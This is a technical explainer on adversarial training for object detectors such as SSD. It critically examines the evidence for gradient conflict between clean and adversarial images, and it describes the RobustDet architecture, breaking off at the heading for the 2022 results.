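# Gradient Conflict Between Clean and Adversarial Images, and Whether One Network Can Hold Robust and Non-Robust Features

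## Detectors, adversarial training and the two kinds of feature

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a neural network produce the wrong output. Image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and object detectors, which find the objects in an image and draw a box around each, are both vulnerable. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks against the network throughout training and train it on the resulting images. Networks trained this way resist attacks better but usually lose accuracy on clean images, which have not been attacked.

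Adversarial training greatly reduces detectors' accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) compared detectors on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs containing 20 kinds of object. A standard SSD, a common fast detector, scored 77.5 mAP (a score out of 100, explained below) on clean images and 1.8 under attack. MTD, an SSD with adversarial training, scored 29.1 under the same kind of attack but only 48.0 on clean images, nearly 30 points below the standard SSD. Dong and colleagues attributed this fall to clean and adversarial images requiring opposing changes to the weights they share, because the detector cannot tell patterns that survive an attack from those that an attack can reverse.

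The 30 points somewhat overstate the loss on clean images, because the two detectors were trained in different set-ups. Zhang and Wang, who devised MTD in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), trained all their models from scratch, and their own standard SSD reached only 72.1 on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu later retrained both detectors under one protocol and tested them against stronger attacks in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023).

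| Figures from | Standard SSD, clean / attacked | MTD, clean / attacked | Clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 77.5 / 1.8 | 48.0 / 29.1 | 29.5 |
| Zhang and Wang | 72.1 / 1.5 | 48.0 / 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 76.2 / 1.3 | 55.3 / 19.6 | 20.9 |

In a matched comparison, adversarial training therefore lowers a detector's clean mAP by 21 to 24 points. The drop can be much smaller for a classifier. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and its clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. This comparison is loose because accuracy and mAP are different scales.

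### What a detector computes

Most detectors have two parts. The backbone, a general image network usually already trained to classify, turns the picture into grids of features. The heads turn those grids into boxes and labels. In *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015), the backbone is VGG-16, a classification network, with its final layers removed. Additional layers then produce progressively coarser grids, so that fine grids are used for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. Each grid cell has a few default boxes of fixed shapes. For each default box, the head outputs one score per class and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. Finally, non-maximum suppression discards boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one.

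Training begins by matching default boxes to the true boxes they overlap by more than half. The loss then has two terms:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\left(L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{loc}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of matched boxes, $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong class scores, and $L_{\text{loc}}$ penalises the distance between predicted and true box coordinates. Both terms depend on the same backbone, so an attack on one also damages the other. Zhang and Wang found that attacking only the classification loss of a standard detector made the boxes worse as well as the labels, and that attacking localisation also harmed the labels.

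To score a detector, an evaluator ranks the predicted boxes for each class by confidence. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Going down the ranking, the evaluator tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found). Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over classes. This mAP is also called AP50, after the 50% overlap threshold. An attack can lower the score by changing a label, removing a box or adding a box where there is no object, and Zhang and Wang found all three errors in the output of their standard detector.

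### The attack

The attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Most of the detector work uses $\epsilon=8$ on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel of value 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear unit with weights $w$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the unit's output rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even when the change to each input stays fixed. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, the input size of the smaller SSD, has 270,000 inputs. The paper's one-step attack applies the same idea to a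 whole network, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and computes how the loss would change with each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. With a step of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 that starts at 103 might go to 105, then 107, then 108, the highest value allowed. Its value can still fall later if the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues took 7 such steps in training on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 in testing. For a detector, the attacker must also choose which loss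 to raise, and the scores under attack given so far come from attacks on the classification loss.

A PGD score is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, since a better attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses lay close together with no outliers, which gave them some grounds for trusting the score. The score also depends on the attack's settings. When Li and colleagues attacked detectors with step sizes from a tenth of the budget to the full budget, a quarter of the budget made the strongest attack.

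### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Since the attacker can leave the image unchanged ($\delta=0$), the adversarial loss inside the brackets is never smaller than the clean loss. A network with zero adversarial loss would also have zero clean loss, so the formula by itself implies no trade-off. A trade-off appears when the network cannot get the adversarial loss that low, and whether it can depends partly on its capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn to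 classify accurately when trained on clean images.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a weighted sum in which clean images keep a term of their own:

$$\tilde L=\lambda\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)$$

They set $\lambda$ to one half. On handwritten digits, this slightly reduced the clean error rate, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. However, their attack took a single step, and classifying digits is an easy task.

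MTD follows the first formula. For each training image, Zhang and Wang made one adversarial image from the classification loss and another from the localisation loss, then updated the weights using whichever gave the higher total loss. The adversarial updates used no clean images, so any change in clean performance was a side effect of training on attacked ones.

### Robust and non-robust features

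A definition of the two kinds of feature comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, scaled so that over the dataset its mean is zero and its variance one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

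$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if a correlation remains after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes within the budget. A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label.

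For a feature that is linear in the pixels, with weights $w$, the worst change within a budget $\epsilon$ lowers $y\cdot f$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights (ignoring the pixel limits at 0 and 255). Its robust usefulness is therefore $\rho-\epsilon\|w\|_1$. At a budget of 8, a feature with usefulness 0.8 and absolute weights summing to 0.05 keeps 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and is robust, while one with usefulness 0.6 and absolute weights summing to 0.2 drops to 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 and is not. Because every feature has the same variance, a pattern that is faint in the pixels needs large weights, so faint patterns tend not to be robust.

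Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether robust or non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this causes the vulnerability to adversarial examples, and they built datasets to isolate each kind of feature. Relying on non-robust features raises the adversarial loss, so adversarial training discourages their use, and the network loses whatever they contributed on clean images.

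The definitions have limits, some of which Ilyas and colleagues state. A robust feature mixed with useless noise would count as "non-robust". The definitions also do not cover every adversarial image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for images that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights without changing any feature of the data. Finally, the definitions concern class labels, but detectors also predict box coordinates, so Dong and colleagues are extending the vocabulary when they apply it to a whole detector.

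### How one update changes another loss

Suppose two losses, $L_a$ and $L_b$, depend on the same weights $\theta$, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be their gradients with respect to those weights. A training step of size $s$ on the first loss moves the weights to $\theta-s\,g_a$. For a small step the second loss then changes by

$$L_b(\theta-s\,g_a)-L_b(\theta)\approx -s\;g_a\cdot g_b$$

with an error of the order of $s^2$. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same approximation to trace how much each training example helped or hurt on a test example. If the inner product is positive, a step on one loss lowers the other as well. If it is zero there is no effect to first order, and if it is negative the other loss rises. The rule is symmetrical, so equal small steps in either direction do equal harm. Gradient conflict, in what follows, means a negative inner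 product between the clean gradient and the adversarial gradient.

Suppose a classifier adds the two features above, each with a positive weight, and the features depend on separate sets of pixels. The loss is the simplest one in Ilyas and colleagues, which is minus the average of the label times the classifier's score. The clean gradient is then (−0.8, −0.6), the negatives of the features' usefulness values. The adversarial gradient consists of the negatives of their robust usefulness values, and the sign of its inner product with the clean gradient depends on the budget.

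| Budget | Robust usefulness of the two features | Inner product | Change in clean loss after an adversarial step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.36 | −0.036 |
| 6.25 | 0.4875 and −0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 and −1.0 | −0.28 | +0.028 |

The second feature is non-robust in every row, but the gradients conflict only in the last. At a budget of 4, the gradients of the two losses already have opposite signs on the second weight, but their inner product is still positive because they share a sign on the first weight, which contributes more. A single inner product over a whole network can hide opposing components in the same way, which is a reason to compute it layer by layer.

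Conflict between the gradients need not do damage, either. At a budget of 8, a step of 0.1 down the sum of the two gradients lowers the clean loss by 0.072 and the adversarial loss by 0.088, even though following either gradient alone would raise the other loss. If the adversarial gradient were four times as long, the same combined step would raise the clean loss by 0.012. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that, in networks that learn several tasks at once, conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own". They hypothesize that the harm comes when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. Sharp curvature makes the first-order formula unreliable, so the dominant task improves less than predicted and the other task worsens more than predicted.

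### Two questions to keep apart

Whether clean and adversarial gradients conflict depends on the network's current weights, so the answer can change during training. Conflict in a finished network must be interpreted with care. At a minimum of the weighted sum of the two losses, $\lambda g_{\text{clean}}+(1-\lambda)g_{\text{adv}}=0$, so over the full training set the two gradients are either both zero or exactly opposed. If they are opposed, the two losses are not minimized by the same weights, but this could be because the network has too little capacity or because robust and non-robust features are incompatible.

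Whether one network can hold both robust and non-robust features, and use each where it helps, depends on what the network can represent. In the two-feature example, a classifier with fixed weights cannot do this, because the second feature should have a positive weight on clean images and zero weight on attacked ones. A larger network could in principle vary that weight from image to image, but it would have to detect from the pixels whether an image had been attacked, and an attacker who knows the network can try to fool that detection too.

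## Measuring the conflict in an SSD detector

Dong and colleagues based their explanation on two tests. In one, they briefly trained a detector on clean or adversarial images and recorded how its loss changed on images of the other kind. In the other, they compared the gradients that clean and adversarial images produce in individual layers. The detector in both tests was an SSD that had already gone through adversarial training with MTD. The conflict they found is therefore a property of an adversarially trained detector with a standard architecture, and they report no such tests on an SSD trained only on clean images. (The caption to their gradient plots calls the detector simply "SSD", but their text describes it as adversarially trained.)

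### The detector they measured

Zhang and Wang designed MTD because the pixel change that most increases a detector's classification loss is often not the one that most increases its localisation loss, a problem that classifiers do not have. When they plotted the gradients of the two losses with respect to the pixels, the gradients differed in size and only partly agreed in direction. An attack on the sum of the two losses can therefore be a compromise that increases neither very much. This disagreement is separate from the conflict between clean and adversarial images, which involves gradients with respect to the weights.

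MTD avoids this by attacking each loss separately and training on the stronger of the two images. Both attacks take a single step of size 8 from the same random point within the budget. Zhang and Wang compared this with simpler choices of attack, all at a budget of 8.

| Attack used in training | Clean mAP | Under classification attack | Under localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
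| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localisation loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of the two losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| The stronger of two separate attacks (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Every adversarially trained version lost between 20 and 33 points on clean images at the same budget. The detector trained against the summed loss lost the most and was also the weakest under the classification attack. Some of the drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from how developers carry out adversarial training, and would not be necessary for robustness.

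Dong and colleagues probably did not test Zhang and Wang's own MTD network. IrisRainbowNeko, who maintains the official code, states in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector (RobustDet)* that MTD came without source code, and supplies a reproduction. The per-class MTD scores in Dong and colleagues' supplement average 48.4 on clean images, 31.0 under the classification attack and 32.4 under the localisation attack. These are close to the published scores but do not match them.

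The two groups' training set-ups also differed. Zhang and Wang trained from scratch and kept batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using averages over a batch of images. Dong and colleagues removed batch normalisation, started adversarial training from a model pre-trained on clean images, and used 20-step PGD attacks. Starting from clean weights is common practice, as Li and colleagues point out, but it means that Dong and colleagues' detector may have kept more of what it learned from clean images than the original MTD could.

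Clean accuracy also drops in detectors other than SSD. In the supplement, Dong and colleagues applied MTD to Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and to YOLOX, which has no default boxes. Clean mAP fell from 69.9 to 53.7 on Faster R-CNN and from 83.6 to 64.2 on YOLOX. However, they ran the conflict tests only on SSD-based detectors. A later survey, *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), cites their account of the trade-off in detectors but does not retest it.

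### The loss-change test

The supplement sets out the test as an algorithm. Call the two batches of images A and B.

1. Compute the detector's loss on B.
2. Train the detector on A for $m$ steps. If A is to be adversarial, attack its images first.
3. Compute the loss on B again and subtract the earlier value.

A negative result means that training on A helped the detector on B, and a positive result means that it did harm. Each training step uses momentum, so that the weights keep some of their earlier motion:

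$$v\leftarrow\mu v-\nabla_\theta L_A(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma v$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. Dong and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 7 steps, found that the loss changed more with more steps, and chose 5. They repeated the test 3,000 times with two randomly chosen batches each time, attacking both the classification and the localisation loss.

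When Dong and colleagues used clean images in both batches, the loss on batch B fell in most cases. When they trained on clean images and tested on adversarial ones, the loss mostly rose. It also mostly rose when they trained on adversarial images and tested on clean ones, and the harm was greater in this case. They concluded that learning clean images and learning adversarial images are conflicting tasks "to some extent".

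The test probably understates how much training on clean images raised the adversarial loss. It used adversarial images generated against the untuned detector, and tuning then changed the detector's weights. A new attack of the same strength on the tuned detector would normally find a loss at least as high.

Dong and colleagues report three of the four possible combinations of clean and adversarial batches. They don't report training on adversarial images and testing on other adversarial images, which makes the harm to clean images harder to interpret. Five steps on a single batch could damage a detector in general, for instance by overfitting to those few images or by moving the weights too far. The clean-to-clean result rules this out for training on clean batches, but not for training on adversarial batches, which have a higher loss and may well produce larger updates. The case for a conflict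 would be much stronger if adversarial steps lowered the loss on other adversarial images while raising it on clean ones. If they raised both, the harm to clean images would be weak evidence of conflict.

### Why a rising loss need not mean opposed gradients

The asymmetry in the results is itself informative. If the first-order rule held, clean and adversarial images would on average do each other equal harm. Since they did not, the steps must have been long enough for the next term to count. For a plain gradient step on A, the loss on B changes by

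$$L_B(\theta-\gamma g_A)-L_B(\theta)\approx-\gamma\,g_A\cdot g_B+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,g_A^{\top}H_B\,g_A$$

$H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B, which describes how sharply that loss curves. Where the loss curves upwards, the added term is positive and grows with the square of the length of the gradient that the detector follows.

Suppose the clean batch's gradient has length 1, the adversarial batch's gradient has length 3, the learning rate is 0.1, and both losses have curvature 1 along both gradients.

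| Inner product of the gradients | Change in clean loss after an adversarial step | Change in adversarial loss after a clean step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.095 | +0.055 |
| 0 | +0.045 | +0.005 |
| +0.3 | +0.015 | −0.025 |

When the inner product is −0.5, both losses rise and the adversarial step does more harm, which is the pattern Dong and colleagues found. But the same pattern appears when the inner product is zero and there is no gradient conflict. Even at +0.3, the adversarial step raises the clean loss.

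Momentum makes curvature more important. The supplement does not give the momentum used in the test, but Dong and colleagues trained their detectors with a momentum of 0.9. With that value and no initial velocity, five steps along a constant gradient move the weights about 13 times as far as one plain step, so the first-order term grows about 13-fold and the curvature term about 170-fold. Repeating the test with one very short step would show which term is responsible, because the curvature term shrinks much faster than the first-order term as the step gets shorter.

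The adversarial loss could also rise after training on clean images simply because MTD's published algorithm minimizes only that loss. Near a minimum, almost any change to the weights raises the loss, including five steps on clean images. The adversarial updates don't aim to reduce the clean loss, so a few steps on clean images can easily lower it.

The interference is still real. Over a few ordinary training steps, training on one kind of image raised the loss on the other, and the test measured this directly, without relying on an approximation. Later work on adversarial training has also turned to measured effects. *ExGrad* (2026) selects and combines candidate updates by how they change the network's margin on adversarial images (roughly, how far it is from a wrong answer), whereas earlier methods used the angles between gradients. The loss-change test cannot establish that the clean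 and adversarial gradients point in opposing directions, so Dong and colleagues examined the gradients themselves.

### The entanglement measure

They defined the gradient entanglement of two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ as

$$R^{g_1}_{g_2}=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{|g_2|^2}$$

and computed it with the clean gradient as $g_1$ and the adversarial gradient as $g_2$, separately for different convolutional layers. In the adversarially trained SSD, Dong and colleagues describe the entanglement as "quite high", with some negative values in the first few layers. They count both the high values and the negative ones as interference.

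They reason that because clean and adversarial images share some features but each kind also has its own, a highly robust network needs one set of parameters for the shared features and two more sets, orthogonal to each other, for the unique ones. After adversarial training, the network should already have learned the shared features well, so only the unique ones need further work. Clean images would then mostly change one of these two sets and adversarial images the other, and the two gradients would be nearly orthogonal. On this view, any large entanglement is a sign that the network has failed to separate the unique features.

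$R$ has a natural interpretation that differs slightly from the paper's. A small step down the clean gradient lowers the adversarial loss by $\gamma\,g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}$, and a step down the adversarial gradient with the same $\gamma$ lowers it by $\gamma|g_{\text{adv}}|^2$. $R$ is the first amount divided by the second. An $R$ of 0.5 means a clean step lowers the adversarial loss half as much as an adversarial step would, while an $R$ of −0.5 means a clean step raises the loss by half as much as an adversarial step would lower it.

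A large positive $R$ therefore means that learning from clean images also helps on adversarial ones, which is the opposite of a conflict. In Dong and colleagues' argument, it would suggest that the network still has shared features to learn, contrary to their assumption that adversarial training has already taught it those features. Only negative values of $R$ are evidence of gradient conflict, and they appeared only in the first few layers.

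$R$ is negative whenever the angle between the gradients is more than 90 degrees. A cosine of −0.2, for example, corresponds to an angle of only about 102 degrees. The paper's description of the gradients as "completely opposite" would require a cosine of −1, so negative values are not enough to support it.

$R$ also mixes direction with length. Written out, it is the cosine of the angle between the gradients multiplied by the ratio of their lengths:

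$$R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{adv}}=\cos(g_{\text{clean}},g_{\text{adv}})\,\frac{|g_{\text{clean}}|}{|g_{\text{adv}}|}$$

Swapping the gradients inverts the ratio, so the measure is asymmetric even though the inner product is symmetric. The lengths and cosines below are invented to show this.

| Clean length | Adversarial length | Cosine | $R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{adv}}$ | $R^{\text{adv}}_{\text{clean}}$ |
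|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.067 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.067 | −0.6 |
| 0.05 | 5 | −0.9 | −0.009 | −90 |

The angle is the same in the first three cases, but the entanglement varies ninefold. This matters because the version that Dong and colleagues report measures how clean updates affect the adversarial loss. The fall in clean accuracy that they set out to explain depends on how adversarial updates affect the clean loss, which $R^{\text{adv}}_{\text{clean}}$ measures.

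The last row of the table resembles an SSD trained only on clean images. Its clean gradient is close to zero because training has nearly minimised the clean loss, while its adversarial gradient is long. The entanglement is therefore near zero, which would suggest that the detector separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly, although its mAP under attack is below 2. In a detector trained only on adversarial images, the entanglement can instead be misleadingly high. Averaged over enough images, its adversarial gradient shrinks as training converges, and dividing by a short length produces a large $R$ even when the cosine is small. Gradients from single batches are noisier, and Dong and colleagues do not report the lengths, so it is hard to say how much of the high entanglement this explains.

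Near-orthogonality is also a doubtful sign of a good network because unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal by chance. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) trains a network to produce images that are both realistic and adversarial. The cosine between the gradients of these two aims moved towards −1 during training, whereas the cosine of two random vectors of that size would rarely exceed 0.001. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt n$. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights, ignoring biases, so chance alone gives cosines of around 0.024. Its largest convolutional layers have about 2.4 million weights, which gives cosines of around 0.0007. Real gradients are not random directions, but noise from small batches does pull their cosines towards zero. Nearly orthogonal gradients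 in a layer may therefore reflect noise rather than a separation of two kinds of feature.

Later researchers have included the gradients' lengths in the measure more deliberately. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), a study of image classifiers, measures conflict by combining the lengths of both gradients with one minus their cosine. Swapping the clean and adversarial gradients changes neither the pair of lengths nor the cosine, and one minus the cosine grows as the gradients turn away from each other. A strongly positive cosine therefore counts as little conflict, whereas it would count as a great deal under Dong and colleagues' reading of $R$.

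### Do the two tests agree?

The loss-change test suggests that clean and adversarial images harm each other. The entanglement values point less clearly in that direction, since the negative ones were confined to the first few layers and the rest appear to have been positive. Whether a small step raises the other loss depends on the inner product over the whole network, which is the sum of the inner products in the separate layers:

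$$g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{\ell}R_\ell\,|g_{\text{adv},\ell}|^2$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. A few negative layers can outweigh many positive ones, but only if the adversarial gradient is long enough in those layers. Suppose that ten layers each have an entanglement of 0.3 and an adversarial gradient of length 1, and that two early layers have an entanglement of −0.3. If the adversarial gradient in the early layers also has length 1, the sum is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and a small clean step lowers the adversarial loss. If its length there is 3, the sum is 3 − 5.4 = −2.4, and the same step raises it.

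Without the lengths, the published entanglement values are compatible with either a negative or a positive total. If the total was negative, the two tests agree, and the conflict lies in the early layers. If it was positive, the losses rose in the first test because the steps were too long for the first-order rule to hold, and the detector had no gradient conflict overall. Reporting the inner product of the full gradients, or their cosine, would have settled this.

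### Classification and localisation

Dong and colleagues also concluded that the conflict is worse for labels than for boxes, based on two observations. When they attacked the adversarially trained detectors, the predicted boxes stayed more accurate than the predicted labels. The classification attack also raised the classification loss by much more than the localisation attack raised the localisation loss. Because class scores also decide which boxes the detector keeps, classification mistakes can make the final boxes worse.

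These observations show how vulnerable each task is to attack, but not whether clean and adversarial learning conflict. A task can be easy to attack even when training on clean images improves its performance under attack. The two losses are also on different scales, so a larger rise in one is not necessarily a worse failure. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the localisation loss depends on errors in box coordinates. A direct test of conflict would compute the inner product of the clean and adversarial gradients for each loss and compare the results, but Dong and colleagues do not report one.

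Scores in mAP at least put the two attacks on the same scale, and they moderately support the claim about vulnerability. On SSD, MTD scored only 2.8 points lower under the classification attack than under the localisation attack. The gap is larger for the other detectors in the supplement by Dong and colleagues, where MTD scored 8.8 under the classification attack and 16.1 under the localisation attack with Faster R-CNN, and 18.1 and 25.2 with YOLOX. The order varies for detectors without adversarial training. Zhang and Wang's standard SSD scored 1.5 under the classification attack and 0.0 under the localisation attack, while that of Dong and colleagues scored 1.8 and 4.5.

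The best evidence on the loss of clean accuracy comes from Zhang and Wang's variants. The detector trained against the classification attack alone scored 46.7 on clean images, 5.2 points below the one trained against the localisation attack alone, so learning to resist attacks on labels reduced clean accuracy more. The per-class scores of Dong and colleagues are compatible with this. MTD lost only 14.2 points on cars but 45.1 on cows, 43.0 on sheep, 39.4 on cats and 38.6 on birds, and animals that resemble one another are plausibly harder to label than to locate. The pattern is rough, though, because MTD also lost 40.7 points on boats and only 19.3 on horses, and the scores do not separate errors in labels from errors in boxes.

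Dong and colleagues add that MTD's detections had low confidence. Among boxes with a confidence above 0.3, the typical confidence was around 0.7 on clean images and 0.6 on adversarial ones. They read this as another symptom of the conflict. But if adversarial training discouraged the use of features that help on clean images, it would lower confidence whether or not the gradients opposed each other when they were measured.

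### From gradients to features

In the last and most ambitious step of their argument, Dong and colleagues infer from the strong interference between gradients that a detector "has a large difficulty" in distinguishing non-robust from robust features. They did not measure any features directly. Neither test identifies a pattern in the images, checks whether it predicts the label, or checks whether an attack can reverse it, all of which Ilyas and colleagues' definitions require.

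Gradient conflict can also occur in a network that separates robust and non-robust features perfectly. In the classifier that adds one feature of each kind, each feature has its own pixels and its own weight. The gradients still conflict at a budget of 8, because a larger weight on the non-robust feature lowers the clean loss and raises the adversarial loss. At a budget of 6.25, the inner product of the two gradients is zero, which would meet Dong and colleagues' standard of orthogonality. But an attacker can still reverse the non-robust feature, and the two gradients still have opposite signs for its weight.

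The same example shows that a network processes a non-robust pattern with the same weights whether or not an attack has reversed it. Clean and adversarial images differ in whether the pattern is reliable, so their gradients naturally oppose each other on one set of weights. This is a problem for the idea that each kind of image has unique features that belong in orthogonal sets of parameters. Separate sets would arise only if attacks also introduced patterns that clean images lack, or if the network processed the same pattern differently after detecting an attack.

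The measurements are therefore compatible with at least two explanations. The detector may be unable to distinguish robust from non-robust features, as Dong and colleagues propose, or it may represent them separately but apply one fixed weight to each, which cannot suit both clean and attacked images. One could test this by freezing the trained detector and checking whether a simple classifier, given only the detector's internal features, could recognise attacked images and recover the labels that non-robust features predict on clean ones. If it could, the obstacle would be the shared weights rather than the detector's ability to distinguish features.

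Making a detector robust may also reduce its accuracy on clean images for reasons that have little to do with alternating between clean and adversarial images in training. *LipSSD* (2026) limits how quickly an SSD's output can change as its input changes. The more robust of its two versions also lost more accuracy on clean images. This kind of limit restricts the detector's use of faint patterns that need large weights, whatever images it is trained on.

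What a remedy has to do depends on which explanation is correct. Dong and colleagues' remedy, RobustDet, applies different convolution kernels to clean and adversarial images. If the obstacle is a single fixed weight for each feature, doing so could remove the conflict without making the detector better at telling the features apart.

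## RobustDet: separate kernels for clean and adversarial images

RobustDet is an SSD with a second network meant to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. That network's output sets the detector's convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. In tests by Dong and colleagues, RobustDet kept almost all of a standard SSD's accuracy on clean images and resisted attacks better than MTD. Li and colleagues later attacked the released RobustDet model with smaller steps, and its score fell below 1 mAP.

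### Mixing the kernels

RobustDet handles an image in three steps.

1. A separate network, the adversarial image discriminator, takes the image and outputs $M$ weights, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$, which add up to 1.
2. Each modified convolutional layer stores $M$ kernels, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, and combines them using those weights: $\dot\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\theta_i$.
3. The layer convolves its input with the combined kernel, and detection continues as in an ordinary SSD.

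Convolution is linear in the kernel, so one convolution with the combined kernel gives the same output as $M$ separate convolutions averaged with the same weights. Combining the kernels first saves computation, but the layer still has to store all $M$ of them. Dong and colleagues took the idea from dynamic convolution, an earlier technique that mixes kernels according to the input.

Suppose two kernels have the values 1.0 and 0.2 at the same position. If the discriminator outputs (0.95, 0.05) for clean images, the combined value is 0.96. If it outputs (0.05, 0.95) for adversarial images, the combined value is 0.24. RobustDet can therefore rely on a non-robust feature in clean images and mostly ignore it in adversarial ones, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. But this only works if the discriminator gives the right output.

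### Training the discriminator

Dong and colleagues recognised this weakness. They wrote that an attack on the discriminator could produce the wrong kernels, which "will be a disaster for the model". To make the discriminator harder to fool, they trained it with a triplet loss, which compares three images at a time:

$$L_{\text{aid}}=\sum\left[\mathrm{JS}\left(D(x^a),D(x^p)\right)-\mathrm{JS}\left(D(x^a),D(x^n)\right)+\gamma\right]_+$$

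$D(x)$ is the discriminator's list of weights for image $x$. The images $x^a$ and $x^p$ are both clean or both adversarial, and $x^n$ is of the other kind. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of each distribution's Kullback-Leibler divergence from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they do not overlap.

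The loss is zero only when the divergence between images of different kinds exceeds the divergence between images of the same kind by at least the margin $\gamma$. Dong and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6, close to the maximum. To reach zero loss with two kernels, the discriminator would have to give about 98% of the weight to one kernel on clean images and about 98% to the other on adversarial images. The loss requires the two kinds of image to get different mixtures, but it does not specify which kernel should serve which kind.

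The discriminator learns only from the adversarial images used in training. Dong and colleagues made these images with the same PGD settings they used to test the detector.

### The reconstruction branch

A second version, RobustDet\*, adds a branch that pulls the features of an adversarial image towards those of its clean original. The branch resembles a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a probability distribution and rebuilds the image from a random sample of that distribution.

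The branch begins at conv4_3, the VGG-16 layer that supplies SSD's first detection grid. There the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature, and draws a random sample $z$ from the resulting distribution. The rest of the detector uses $z$ as its features during training, and a decoder $G$ also uses $z$ to rebuild the clean image $x$:

$$L_{\text{re}}=\|G(z)-x\|^2$$

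The reconstruction target is the clean image even when the input is adversarial. Features from the two versions of an image therefore have to lead to the same reconstruction, which encourages the features to be similar. Another term, $L_{\text{kld}}$, keeps the feature distributions close to a standard normal so that their standard deviations cannot shrink to zero. At test time, the detector uses $\mu$ directly instead of sampling.

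The full training loss is

$$L=0.75\,(L_{\text{det}}+3L_{\text{aid}})+0.16\,L_{\text{re}}+5\,L_{\text{kld}}$$

where $L_{\text{det}}$ is the ordinary detection loss.

### The scores reported in 2022

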